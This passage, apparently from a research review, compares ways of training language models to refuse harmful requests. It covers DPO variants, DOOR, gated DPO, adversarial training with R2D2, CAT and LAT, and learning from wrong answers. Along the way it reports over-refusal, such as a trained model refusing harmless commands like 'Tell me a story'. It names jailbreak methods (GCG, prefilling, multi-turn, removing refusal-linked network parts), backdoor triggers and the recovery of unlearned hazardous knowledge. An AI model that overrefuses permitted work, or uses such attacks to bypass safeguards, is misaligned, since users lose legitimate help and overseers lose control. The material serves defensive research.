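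Squeezing may still matter for longer answers. Two long answers usually diverge early, and after that the model predicts the next token of each from different preceding text. Promotion and suppression then act at different positions, where they can't offset each other as they do for a single token. Ren and Sutherland's evidence came from whole answers and showed probability concentrating on the tokens the model already favoured. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* claims only that the effects of gradient ascent help explain certain unexpected behaviour in DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the simpler setting with fixed internal states, on the grounds that several effects seen there also appear in real fine-tuning.

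Kim and colleagues place more emphasis on interactions between training examples. One training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more probable, along with a different answer of similar meaning, but one step on a whole dataset made many preferred answers less probable. They suggest that updates for one answer also affect others with related meanings. Razin and colleagues found that a preferred answer can become less probable even in training on a single prompt. The results may differ because Razin and colleagues reported the largest fall over a whole run, while Kim and colleagues measured one step. Related examples seem to make displacement worse without being necessary for it.

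### Choosing pairs that differ

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues' analysis gives a score that a trainer can compute before training. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal states across the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

and a high value means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test it, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On general preference data, the ranking by score exactly matched the ranking by displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more probable. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final internal states, predicted almost nothing.

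The raw score also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so the researchers corrected the score for length before using it as a filter in the safety experiment. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding ordinary likelihood training on the preferred answers also prevented this, but the filter increased refusals more.

High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals. DPO also worked properly on another dataset, in which people had labelled answers from a variety of models. A safety trainer could therefore probably avoid much of the problem by pairing each refusal with an answer that complies. The researchers don't claim that harmful displacement is common, and many developers have used DPO successfully.

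### Weakening the push on rejected answers

Another approach is to keep the pairs and change the loss. Mouiche and Bahi, whose method stopped preferred answers from losing probability in a small Pythia model, multiply the rejected answer's term in $\Delta$ by a gate:

$$g = \sigma(\alpha(s - \tau))$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. With the default settings for whole answers, $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the gate is almost 1 when $s$ is 0.3, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.10, and about 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05, and it never quite reaches zero.

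The gate also strengthens promotion. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has lowered the rejected answer's log-probability by 20 while leaving the preferred answer unchanged. In ordinary DPO, this wide gap reduces the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ in the weight from 0.5 to 0.12. With a gate of 0.08, the rejected answer counts for much less, so the factor is still 0.46. Compared with ordinary DPO, the push on the preferred answer is nearly four times as strong, and the push on the rejected one is about a third as strong.

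Negative preference optimization (NPO) at first pushes down even an already unlikely answer at full strength, whereas the gate would be nearly closed for such an answer from the first step. The gate should therefore reduce squeezing when a safety trainer uses harmful answers that the model would rarely write itself.

The table compares the gate with two other changes to DPO on Pythia-410M. IPO trains toward a gap of fixed size, and Cal-DPO trains toward fixed targets instead of an ever-wider gap. All figures are changes in log-probability.

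| Method | Gap between the answers | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and gated DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses by the same amount but had quite different effects on everything else, so the gap is a poor guide to whether training went well. Cal-DPO did almost as well as gated DPO, which suggests that it matters most to stop rewarding an ever-larger gap, and that there are several ways to do so.

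The size of the problem varies widely between models. On the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On a second dataset, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers became more probable even without a gate. The gated version raised the probability of preferred answers in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Language-model judges preferred replies from this and other gated methods in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, though on only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi didn't test refusals or attacks, so the benefit for safety training is still a prediction.

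Suppression may be more useful at some stages of training than at others. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the promotion and suppression halves of DPO and checked, throughout training, whether each moved the model toward the answers it would give once trained. On prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from promotion. On prompts from a different dataset, promotion moved the model toward its final answers early in training, and suppression did so later. During the rest of training, each half moved the model away from those answers, but removing either one then still made the finished model worse. Gradually shifting the weight from promotion to suppression gave better results than standard DPO on all the models they tried.

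This is some evidence that suppression helps DPO carry over to new prompts, but it comes from training for helpfulness, and the result might differ for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also warn that squeezing describes a single push in isolation and can mislead when applied to a whole training run that combines promotion with suppression.

### Separating promotion from suppression

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, object to the shared weight in DPO. Once a refusal has become somewhat more probable relative to the harmful answer, DPO largely stops promoting it, even if the model still doesn't refuse reliably. Their method, DOOR, gives each half its own loss:

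$$-\log p(y^+ \mid x, y^-_1, \dots, y^-_k) + \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$$

The first term is recovery training, which promotes a refusal $y^+$ after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $y^-$. The second is NPO, where $r$ is the harmful answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model.

The earlier example with four one-token answers shows the difference. We leave out the harmful beginnings, set $\beta$ to 1, and choose the step sizes so that every method takes the same first step.

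| | Harmful | Partly harmful | Refusal | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After one step of either method | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| After five steps of DPO | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| After five steps of DOOR | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

DPO raises the refusal's logit and lowers the harmful answer's, but both effects weaken as the gap between the two answers widens. It never changes the logit of the partly harmful answer. In DOOR, only the suppression weakens, leaving ordinary refusal training, which lowers the logit of every answer except the refusal.

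A weighted version gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal. Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power 0.2. A word such as "cannot" that DPO had made 32 times as probable would count double.

They trained on 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, plus 400 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The results for Llama-3-8B are below. AutoDAN is an attack that searches for readable prompts, and the multi-turn attack leads up to a harmful request over several messages. Other researchers had trained the circuit-breaker model, which is public, on different data.

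| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

DPO defended much worse against prefilling than the other three methods that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves. When a response began with harmful text, the DPO-trained model assigned refusal words a lower probability than the original model did. This is likelihood displacement again, but harmful answers did not increase as they did for Razin and colleagues, probably because these pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer rather than with another refusal.

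None of these four methods did much against multi-turn attacks. In the Llama test of 94 conversations, the best method, weighted DOOR, stopped only seven more attacks than no training. Weighted DOOR did better on Gemma-2-2B, reducing the attack success rate from 55.4% to 34.7%, but DPO (44.6%) beat plain DOOR (52.5%). The researchers suggest that the training data lacked long conversations. Circuit breakers did far better against these attacks, so not all safety training has this weakness.

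The GCG and AutoDAN figures are probably too low for every trained model, because the researchers built those attacks against the original models and reused them. An attacker with the weights could run a new search against each trained model.

Llama's general ability hardly changed. Gemma's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 53.6% to 47.8% after DPO, and to 50.7% after weighted DOOR. The over-refusal figures are hard to interpret because the test probably included some harmful requests. The original Llama model refused 40.9% of 350 requests from XSTest, which has only 250 harmless ones.

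### Two opposite results for refusal training

Refusal training defended against prefilling much better here than in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. In that paper, prefilling succeeded 85% of the time against Mistral after refusal training, but never after Safe Unlearning, which added NPO. Here, prefilling succeeded only 7.1% of the time against Llama after refusal training, and adding NPO made little further difference.

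The main reason is that only Zhao and colleagues included harmful beginnings in their refusal training. When they left them out, the models tended to become more vulnerable as the prefilled text got longer.

DOOR therefore gives a better estimate of what suppression adds than *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, where the refusal-trained model saw no harmful answers. In DOOR, the models with and without suppression both trained on harmful text. Adding NPO reduced the success rate of prefilling by 1.6 percentage points on Llama and by 0.1 on Gemma, where it was already only 1.0%. It reduced the success rate of GCG by five points on both models. Suppression seems to add little against prefilling, which recovery training rehearses, and somewhat more against GCG, which it doesn't.

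Comparing DPO with refusal training is harder because the main results don't show whether the DPO model was also trained on harmful beginnings. In a separate test, adding them helped DPO too, but less than it helped refusal training. That fits the argument that DPO is poor at promoting refusals, and makes it unlikely that the data alone explains DPO's 21.0%.

A measurement by Zhao and colleagues also complicates the explanation that Safe Unlearning succeeds because suppression acts on the whole harmful answer. They compared the trained models' predictions with the original model's at each token position. DPO and NPO had mainly changed predictions for the first few tokens, while recovery training had changed predictions for later tokens more evenly.

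This could be because all the tokens of an answer share one NPO weight, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the researchers' setting, making only the first token 1,000 times less probable cuts the weight from 1 to about 0.06, and training nearly stops before the later tokens have changed. The weighted version suppressed later tokens much better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its lower emphasis on unimportant words in refusals, which may also occur in harmful answers. But its formula also applies NPO to each token separately, so a very unlikely first token would no longer keep the later ones from being trained.

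Safe Unlearning used NPO on whole answers and still stopped prefilling attacks completely on Mistral. It trained on five different harmful answers to each request and used a different balance of losses. Either difference might matter, but neither study tested them against each other.

### How much of the network refusals depend on

An attacker who has a model's weights can sometimes disable its refusals by removing a small part of the network, with little effect on its other abilities. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) found that two newer defences, weighted DOOR and circuit breakers, have the same weakness, although the damage depended on how the part was removed.

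Their own defence also trains with DPO. It first identifies the parts of the network that refusals depend on most, then switches them off a few at a time during training, so the model must learn to refuse using other parts. At the end it switches the original parts back on. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, the only model on which they tested weighted DOOR. The first three rows are average harmfulness scores from 0 to 1.

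| Test | No added training | Weighted DOOR | Addition by Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the network, first method | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Removing parts of the network, second method | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Removing an internal feature linked to refusal | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Reworded requests, attack success rate | 41.6% | 35.4% | 13.2% |
| Over-refusal | 2% | 9% | 4% |

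DPO alone doesn't explain the improvement. The score in the first row was 0.52 with no parts switched off and 0.50 with random parts switched off. All three versions used the same loss and training examples, so how a model learns to refuse can matter as much as which outputs the loss promotes and suppresses.

The improved resistance to reworded requests is more surprising, because the training included no such attacks. All four models tested improved, though Llama-3.2-3B still complied with 33.0% of reworded requests, down from 53.1%. A stronger attack that removed three times as much of the Gemma network raised the score only from 0.23 to 0.27. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't consider attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples, though anyone with the weights can do that too.

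## Adversarial training with a pull toward and a push away

The preference methods above trained on a fixed set of requests, so an attacker could search for a new prompt once training had finished. In adversarial training, the trainer does that search during training, repeatedly looking for inputs that still get a harmful answer out of the model as it changes, and trains on those.

### The training loop

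Each example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y^-$ and a safe answer $y^+$, usually a short refusal. One round of training has two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, search for an altered request $x'$ that makes the current model likely to give $y^-$.
2. With $x'$ fixed, update the weights to reduce

$$-\log p(y^+ \mid x') + A(y^- \mid x') + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term is the toward loss, which promotes the refusal. $A$ is the away loss, which suppresses the harmful answer. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, with no attack applied.

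The away loss has two versions. One is the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1 - p(y^- \mid x'))$, which can't fall below zero. The other is gradient ascent, $\log p(y^- \mid x')$, which has no lower bound.

The search matters especially for the away loss. A model that already refuses the plain request gives the harmful answer a low probability, so the away loss has little to suppress. The harmful answer is likely on $x'$, the prompt the search finds, so there the away loss can lower its probability while the toward loss raises that of the wanted response.

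The retain loss is hard to do without. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) describes a related defence that trains a model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. A model trained this way without the retain loss produced only nonsense.

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues' version, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), trains against GCG, the attack that searches for text to add to a request. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes, far too long to run a new one at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of attack prompts, improves a few slightly in each round, and occasionally replaces part of the pool to keep it varied. Its toward loss always promotes the same refusal, and its away loss is the bounded one.

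GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, a Mistral 7B model trained this way, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13B version. Averaged over all the attacks tested, however, both Llama models were more robust than R2D2, so R2D2's lead was specific to GCG, the attack used in its training.

A closer comparison is Zephyr 7B, which other developers built from the same base model without adversarial training. R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did. The gains were smaller against PAIR, TAP (which is similar to PAIR), and Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a language model writes new prompts modelled on earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

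The model seemed to keep most of its general performance, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench compared with 6.5 for the standard instruction-tuned Mistral. But *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a serious problem that showed up in conversation with the model but not on MT-Bench. The model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?"

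They wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, the style of most HarmBench requests. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them, while Zephyr answered them all. The R2D2 model also refused 308 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, while Zephyr refused none. It answered some harmful requests when they were worded politely instead of as commands, so it had evidently learned, in part, to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands.

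The usual benchmarks did not reveal this. Researchers normally run MMLU without the *chat template*, the markers that identify the input as a conversation, and the R2D2 model had learned to refuse mainly when those markers were present. MT-Bench includes the template, but its questions are worded differently from the training requests.

R2D2 doesn't always cause such severe over-refusal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat, which then answered 93.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, down from 97.6% before the training. They used different test requests from Mazeika and colleagues and counted refusals by phrase matching, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The starting model probably mattered as well, since Llama 2 Chat had already learned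 to tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, while Mazeika and colleagues started from a base model.

### Changing vectors instead of words

A model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues search for attacks by shifting these numbers slightly in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. This is much easier than choosing words, because the gradient gives the direction immediately. CAT took less than 1/299 of the computation that R2D2 needed.

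Nobody can type a shifted embedding, so CAT is useful only if the protection carries over to attacks made of words. The table shows how far it did, on 40 harmful requests. (CAPO is a variant described below.)

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None added | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
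| Gemma 2B | None added | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | None added | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

(The paper's results table labels the Zephyr CAT model as CAPO, but its text and list of settings show that it is CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%.)

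CAT sharply reduced GCG's success on every model. Its effect on PAIR's success ranged from none on Phi-3-Mini to a drop of more than 77 points on Zephyr. CAT caused much less over-refusal than R2D2, except on Phi-3-Mini. All the models lost some conversational quality.

CAPO replaces the separate toward and away losses with a preference loss, in which $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model:

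$$\left(\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x')}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This is IPO, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap, with an attack added. Only the model in training gets the altered request. When Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked the reference model, in a DPO version, training became unstable. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target gap is 2, so training aims to make the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer under attack $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original model's odds without an attack. Beyond that point the loss narrows the gap again, so neither promotion nor suppression can continue without limit. They could therefore leave out the retain loss.

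On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO blocked PAIR completely and caused less over-refusal than CAT. But an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPO and never against CAT.

The researchers also trained with the same preference loss but without the search, which changed GCG's success rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points, or one request, on either Gemma or Phi-3-Mini. NPO without a search did no better. In these experiments, the robustness came from training on attacked inputs, and the loss function alone contributed almost nothing.

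### Bounded or unbounded?

R2D2 uses the bounded away loss, and CAT uses the unbounded one. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the bounded version but could not find a model that was both robust and of any use. They give no figures for these runs.

The unbounded version is risky because its push doesn't fade as the harmful answer becomes rarer. In early experiments, the away loss dominated training, and models with a very large away loss stopped answering harmless requests. Too much of the toward loss caused similar problems.

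Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave each loss a cut-off, below which its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its normal size. They usually set it at 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If each loss is an average over tokens, as training software usually computes it, promotion nearly stops once a typical refusal token has a probability of 61%, and suppression nearly stops once a typical harmful token is down to 0.7%. (The formula in the paper has the inequality backwards and would weaken the gradient above the cut-off. The description in the appendix makes the intention clear.)

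One possible reason the bounded loss failed is that they may have applied it to the whole answer at once, though this is an inference they did not test. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about one in a million, so a bounded loss on the whole string barely pushes the model away from it. The table shows how much each version would lower the logit of a single token in a 20-token answer, for a step size of 1.

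| Probability of each token | Unbounded | Bounded, token by token | Bounded, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.045 |

With 20 equally likely tokens, the whole-answer version cannot lower a logit by more than one twentieth. It has a noticeable effect only when the search has made the entire harmful answer likely. Otherwise, nearly all of the training effect would come from the toward loss, and the method would amount to refusal training on attacked inputs.

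It isn't clear from the published formulas whether R2D2 computes the away loss over the whole string or token by token. Mazeika and colleagues write the loss for the whole target string. Sheshadri and colleagues, who modelled theirs on it, write it for the whole answer in their safety training and token by token in their unlearning experiments. R2D2's code would show which version it uses. If it uses the whole-string version, the away loss may have contributed little to R2D2's results.

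The bounded loss can produce a usable model. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 7B Chat against attacks on embeddings, much as in CAT. GCG's success rate fell from 16.8% to 1.9%, and the model still answered 94.4% of harmless requests. Its MT-Bench score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.633 to 0.622. Since Llama 2 Chat already refused most harmful requests, this was easier than making Mistral or Zephyr safe.

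### How much suppression a model can take

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports training six models with CAT and finding that the original cut-offs made them much less useful. Fu and Wang relaxed the toward cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 and the away cut-off from −5 to −3, so that both pressures would ease off sooner. If the cut-offs are read as per-token values, promotion then nearly stops once the typical token probability rises to 37%, and suppression once it falls to 5%.

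They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci003, an old OpenAI model, after adjusting for length.

| Model | Before training | Original cut-offs | Relaxed cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 23.6% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 52.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
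| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 41.8% |

Relaxing the cut-offs helped Vicuna considerably and three other models a little. It made no real difference to Llama 2 and made Llama 3.1 worse. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16% even with the relaxed settings, so the cut-offs can't have been the main cause of that drop.

The experiment doesn't show whether the away loss caused this damage, because Fu and Wang changed both cut-offs together and never trained without the away loss. They also don't report attack success with the original cut-offs, so it is unknown how much relaxing them reduced robustness. With the relaxed cut-offs, training reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral from 74.6% to 7.4%, and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%.

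The damage to Mistral looks much worse here than in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, where a CAT-trained Mistral answered every harmless request. The two groups used different versions of Mistral and trained different parts of the network. They also measured different things, and a model that answers every request can still answer badly.

Fu and Wang's remedy adds a penalty that keeps the embedding matrix, the table of the model's embeddings, from stretching some directions much more than others. Vicuna's win rate rose to 65.1% and Mistral's to 29.1%, with attack success rates mostly within a few percentage points of those for CAT. Llama 3.1's win rate fell further, to 29.7%.

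However, these runs also used a lower weight on the toward and away losses, 0.1 instead of 0.5, and that alone could have preserved some usefulness. Varying the strength of the penalty had little consistent effect on either robustness or usefulness, which makes the lower weight a more plausible cause. Fu and Wang attribute this lack of effect to the optimiser, which rescales gradients. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show whether the weight or the penalty preserved usefulness.

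### Attacks on internal states

Latent adversarial training (LAT), introduced in earlier work, attacks the model from the inside by changing the numbers that several of its layers compute as it reads the prompt. The size of these changes has a fixed limit. The idea is that later layers represent more abstract features, so one change there may substitute for many different wordings of the prompt.

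Earlier versions of the attack only steered the model away from the wanted answer. Sheshadri and colleagues' version also steers it toward a harmful answer, raising the probability of that answer while lowering that of the refusal. Training then reverses both. They also tested the older kind of attack, which only makes the refusal less likely. Training against it harmed general performance less but left the model much more vulnerable to GCG and prefilling. Pushing a model away from its refusal doesn't lead it to any particular harmful answer, so the model may have had weaker examples to learn from.

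The main results for Llama-3-8B are below. The middle row uses the toward and away losses on ordinary requests, with no search, and the last row combines attacks on embeddings with attacks on internal states.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Toward and away losses, no search | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 100% | 63.9% |
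| Toward and away losses, with attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 99.8% | 61.3% |

The researchers estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge counted as successes were false alarms, so the true success rates may be lower. They could still jailbreak the trained model by hand.

The middle row seems to contradict Xhonneux and colleagues, who found no gain without a search. Here the two losses alone cut GCG's success by four fifths, although PAIR became somewhat more successful. The training data may explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues suppressed full harmful answers generated with Zephyr. Xhonneux and colleagues instead used HarmBench's target strings, and a GCG target is typically just the opening of an answer that agrees to the request. Safe Unlearning also suppressed full answers and reduced GCG's success without a search.

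Most of the improvement in removing *backdoors* came from the search for attacks. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt, and then gives harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors with DPO without knowing the phrases. On one of them, the harmlessness score with the phrase present rose only from −12.9 to −8.7. When they used the same loss but also attacked the model's internal states during training, it rose to 2.7. Ordinary DPO training didn't trigger the hidden behaviour, so it had few examples of it to correct.

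LAT did less to make suppressed knowledge hard to recover. The researchers used the bounded away loss to make Zephyr forget hazardous biology. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 37.4% without LAT and to 26.9% with it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then retrained each model repeatedly on two of the forgotten examples, and accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

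Other groups have since changed both parts of the method. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as a baseline but writes LAT's away loss in the unbounded form. Results under the name "LAT" may therefore come from different objectives. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed harmful answer from the search, and reports that this exposes the model to a wider range of harmful behaviour in training and improves robustness without making the model less useful.

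### Removing one of the terms

None of these studies reports running the same adversarial training with the toward loss alone, the away loss alone and both. The closest comparison is an experiment in which Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to forget Harry Potter. One version of the training only promoted a generic rewriting of the books, while the other also had an away loss on the original text. Neither version used a search. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how familiar the model still seemed with the books.

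| Training | Questions in Spanish | Jailbreak prompts | Given a summary | Given an excerpt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 | 46.7% |
| Toward loss only | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 46.3% |
| Toward and away losses | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 45.6% |
| Toward and away losses, with LAT | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 43.9% |

The away loss added almost nothing, and the model trained with it recovered more of what it had forgotten when given a summary of the books. The search improved every forgetting score, but the model lost some general knowledge. Promotion may have had an unusual advantage here because the rewritten books supplied a replacement for each passage. The toward loss therefore acted on the whole text, while training toward a fixed refusal changes little beyond the start of a reply.

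*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a defence that pulls some internal states together and pushes others apart. Removing one of the pushing terms left overall performance about the same, but made the defence weaker against text attacks and stronger against attacks on embeddings. A test of the away loss in safety training would therefore need more than one kind of attack, because the result could depend on the kind used.

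## Learning from right and wrong answers in reinforcement learning

A program can often check whether the answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right, so developers can train a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program checks them, and training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Suppression works much better here than in unlearning. Suppressing wrong answers can improve a model even without promoting right ones, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent on a fixed set of answers soon made models useless.

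### Splitting the objective

If a right answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, minus the average reward on a problem $x$ is

$$L = -\sum_{y \text{ right}} p(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} p(y \mid x)$$

The first sum is a promotion objective and the second a suppression objective. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, call them positive and negative sample reinforcement. (This is not the group that wrote *AdvPrefix*.)

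There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so training estimates the sums from answers sampled from the model. Each right sample gets a step of ordinary likelihood training, and each wrong one gets a step of gradient ascent on the loss. *AGPO* (2026) uses this form, weighting $\log p$ by $\lambda$ for right answers and by −1 for wrong ones.

On average, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones are the same objective. Every answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total for right ones by the same amount. This is a case of a standard result, restated in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), that subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient when the samples come from the current model. The two differ in practice because training uses few samples, takes steps of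 finite size and often reuses a batch for several updates.

Suppose a model has two right answers, A and B, each with a probability of 0.25, and one wrong answer with a probability of 0.50. Training draws one answer and takes a step of size 1 on the logits. Averaged over all draws, promoting the right answers and suppressing the wrong one have the same effect, and each raises the logits of A and B by 0.125 and lowers that of the wrong answer by 0.25. But a single promotion step on A raises A's logit by 0.75 and lowers B's by 0.25, which makes A about 2.7 times as probable as B although both are right. The next draw is then more likely to be A. A suppression step on the wrong answer raises the logits of A and B equally.

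### One try and many tries

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. To study learning from right and wrong answers separately, they trained on one kind and ignored samples of the other. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

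The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used method that trains on both right and wrong answers.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries | AMC, 1 try | AMC, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
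| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

With one try, suppression alone did about as well as the other methods, though it never trained on a right answer. With many tries, it kept everything the original model could do. Promotion alone made the model worse than the original from four tries upward on MATH. (The AIME figures are less certain, because that test has only 30 problems and a gap of 6.6 points is two of them.)

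Promotion did even worse on Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Suppression alone brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with the mode on, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Promotion alone gave no improvement, and on MATH and AMC23 it lowered the chance of solving a problem within several tries.

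### Why suppression keeps variety

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the logit gradients. Promoting a token lowers the logits of all the others, including those that would have started a different right solution. Repeating this makes the model increasingly certain of the solutions it has already found. Suppressing a token favours alternatives to which the model already assigns high probability. Suppression is also weakest where the model is most certain, so it hardly affects the ordinary grammar and correct arithmetic in a wrong answer.

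Their measurements of *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, are consistent with this. Entropy stayed close to the original model's under suppression and fell quickly under promotion.

However, the gradient alone doesn't guarantee variety. The outcome depends on which tokens training suppresses, because suppressing an already unlikely token shifts probability toward the most likely one. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the weight on selected tokens in wrong answers. Increasing the weight on the most probable fifth of tokens raised entropy, while increasing it on the least probable fifth lowered entropy, consistent with the squeezing effect. Suppression probably preserved variety for Zhu and colleagues because a model's own samples consist mainly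 of tokens to which it assigns high probability.

### When suppression alone fails

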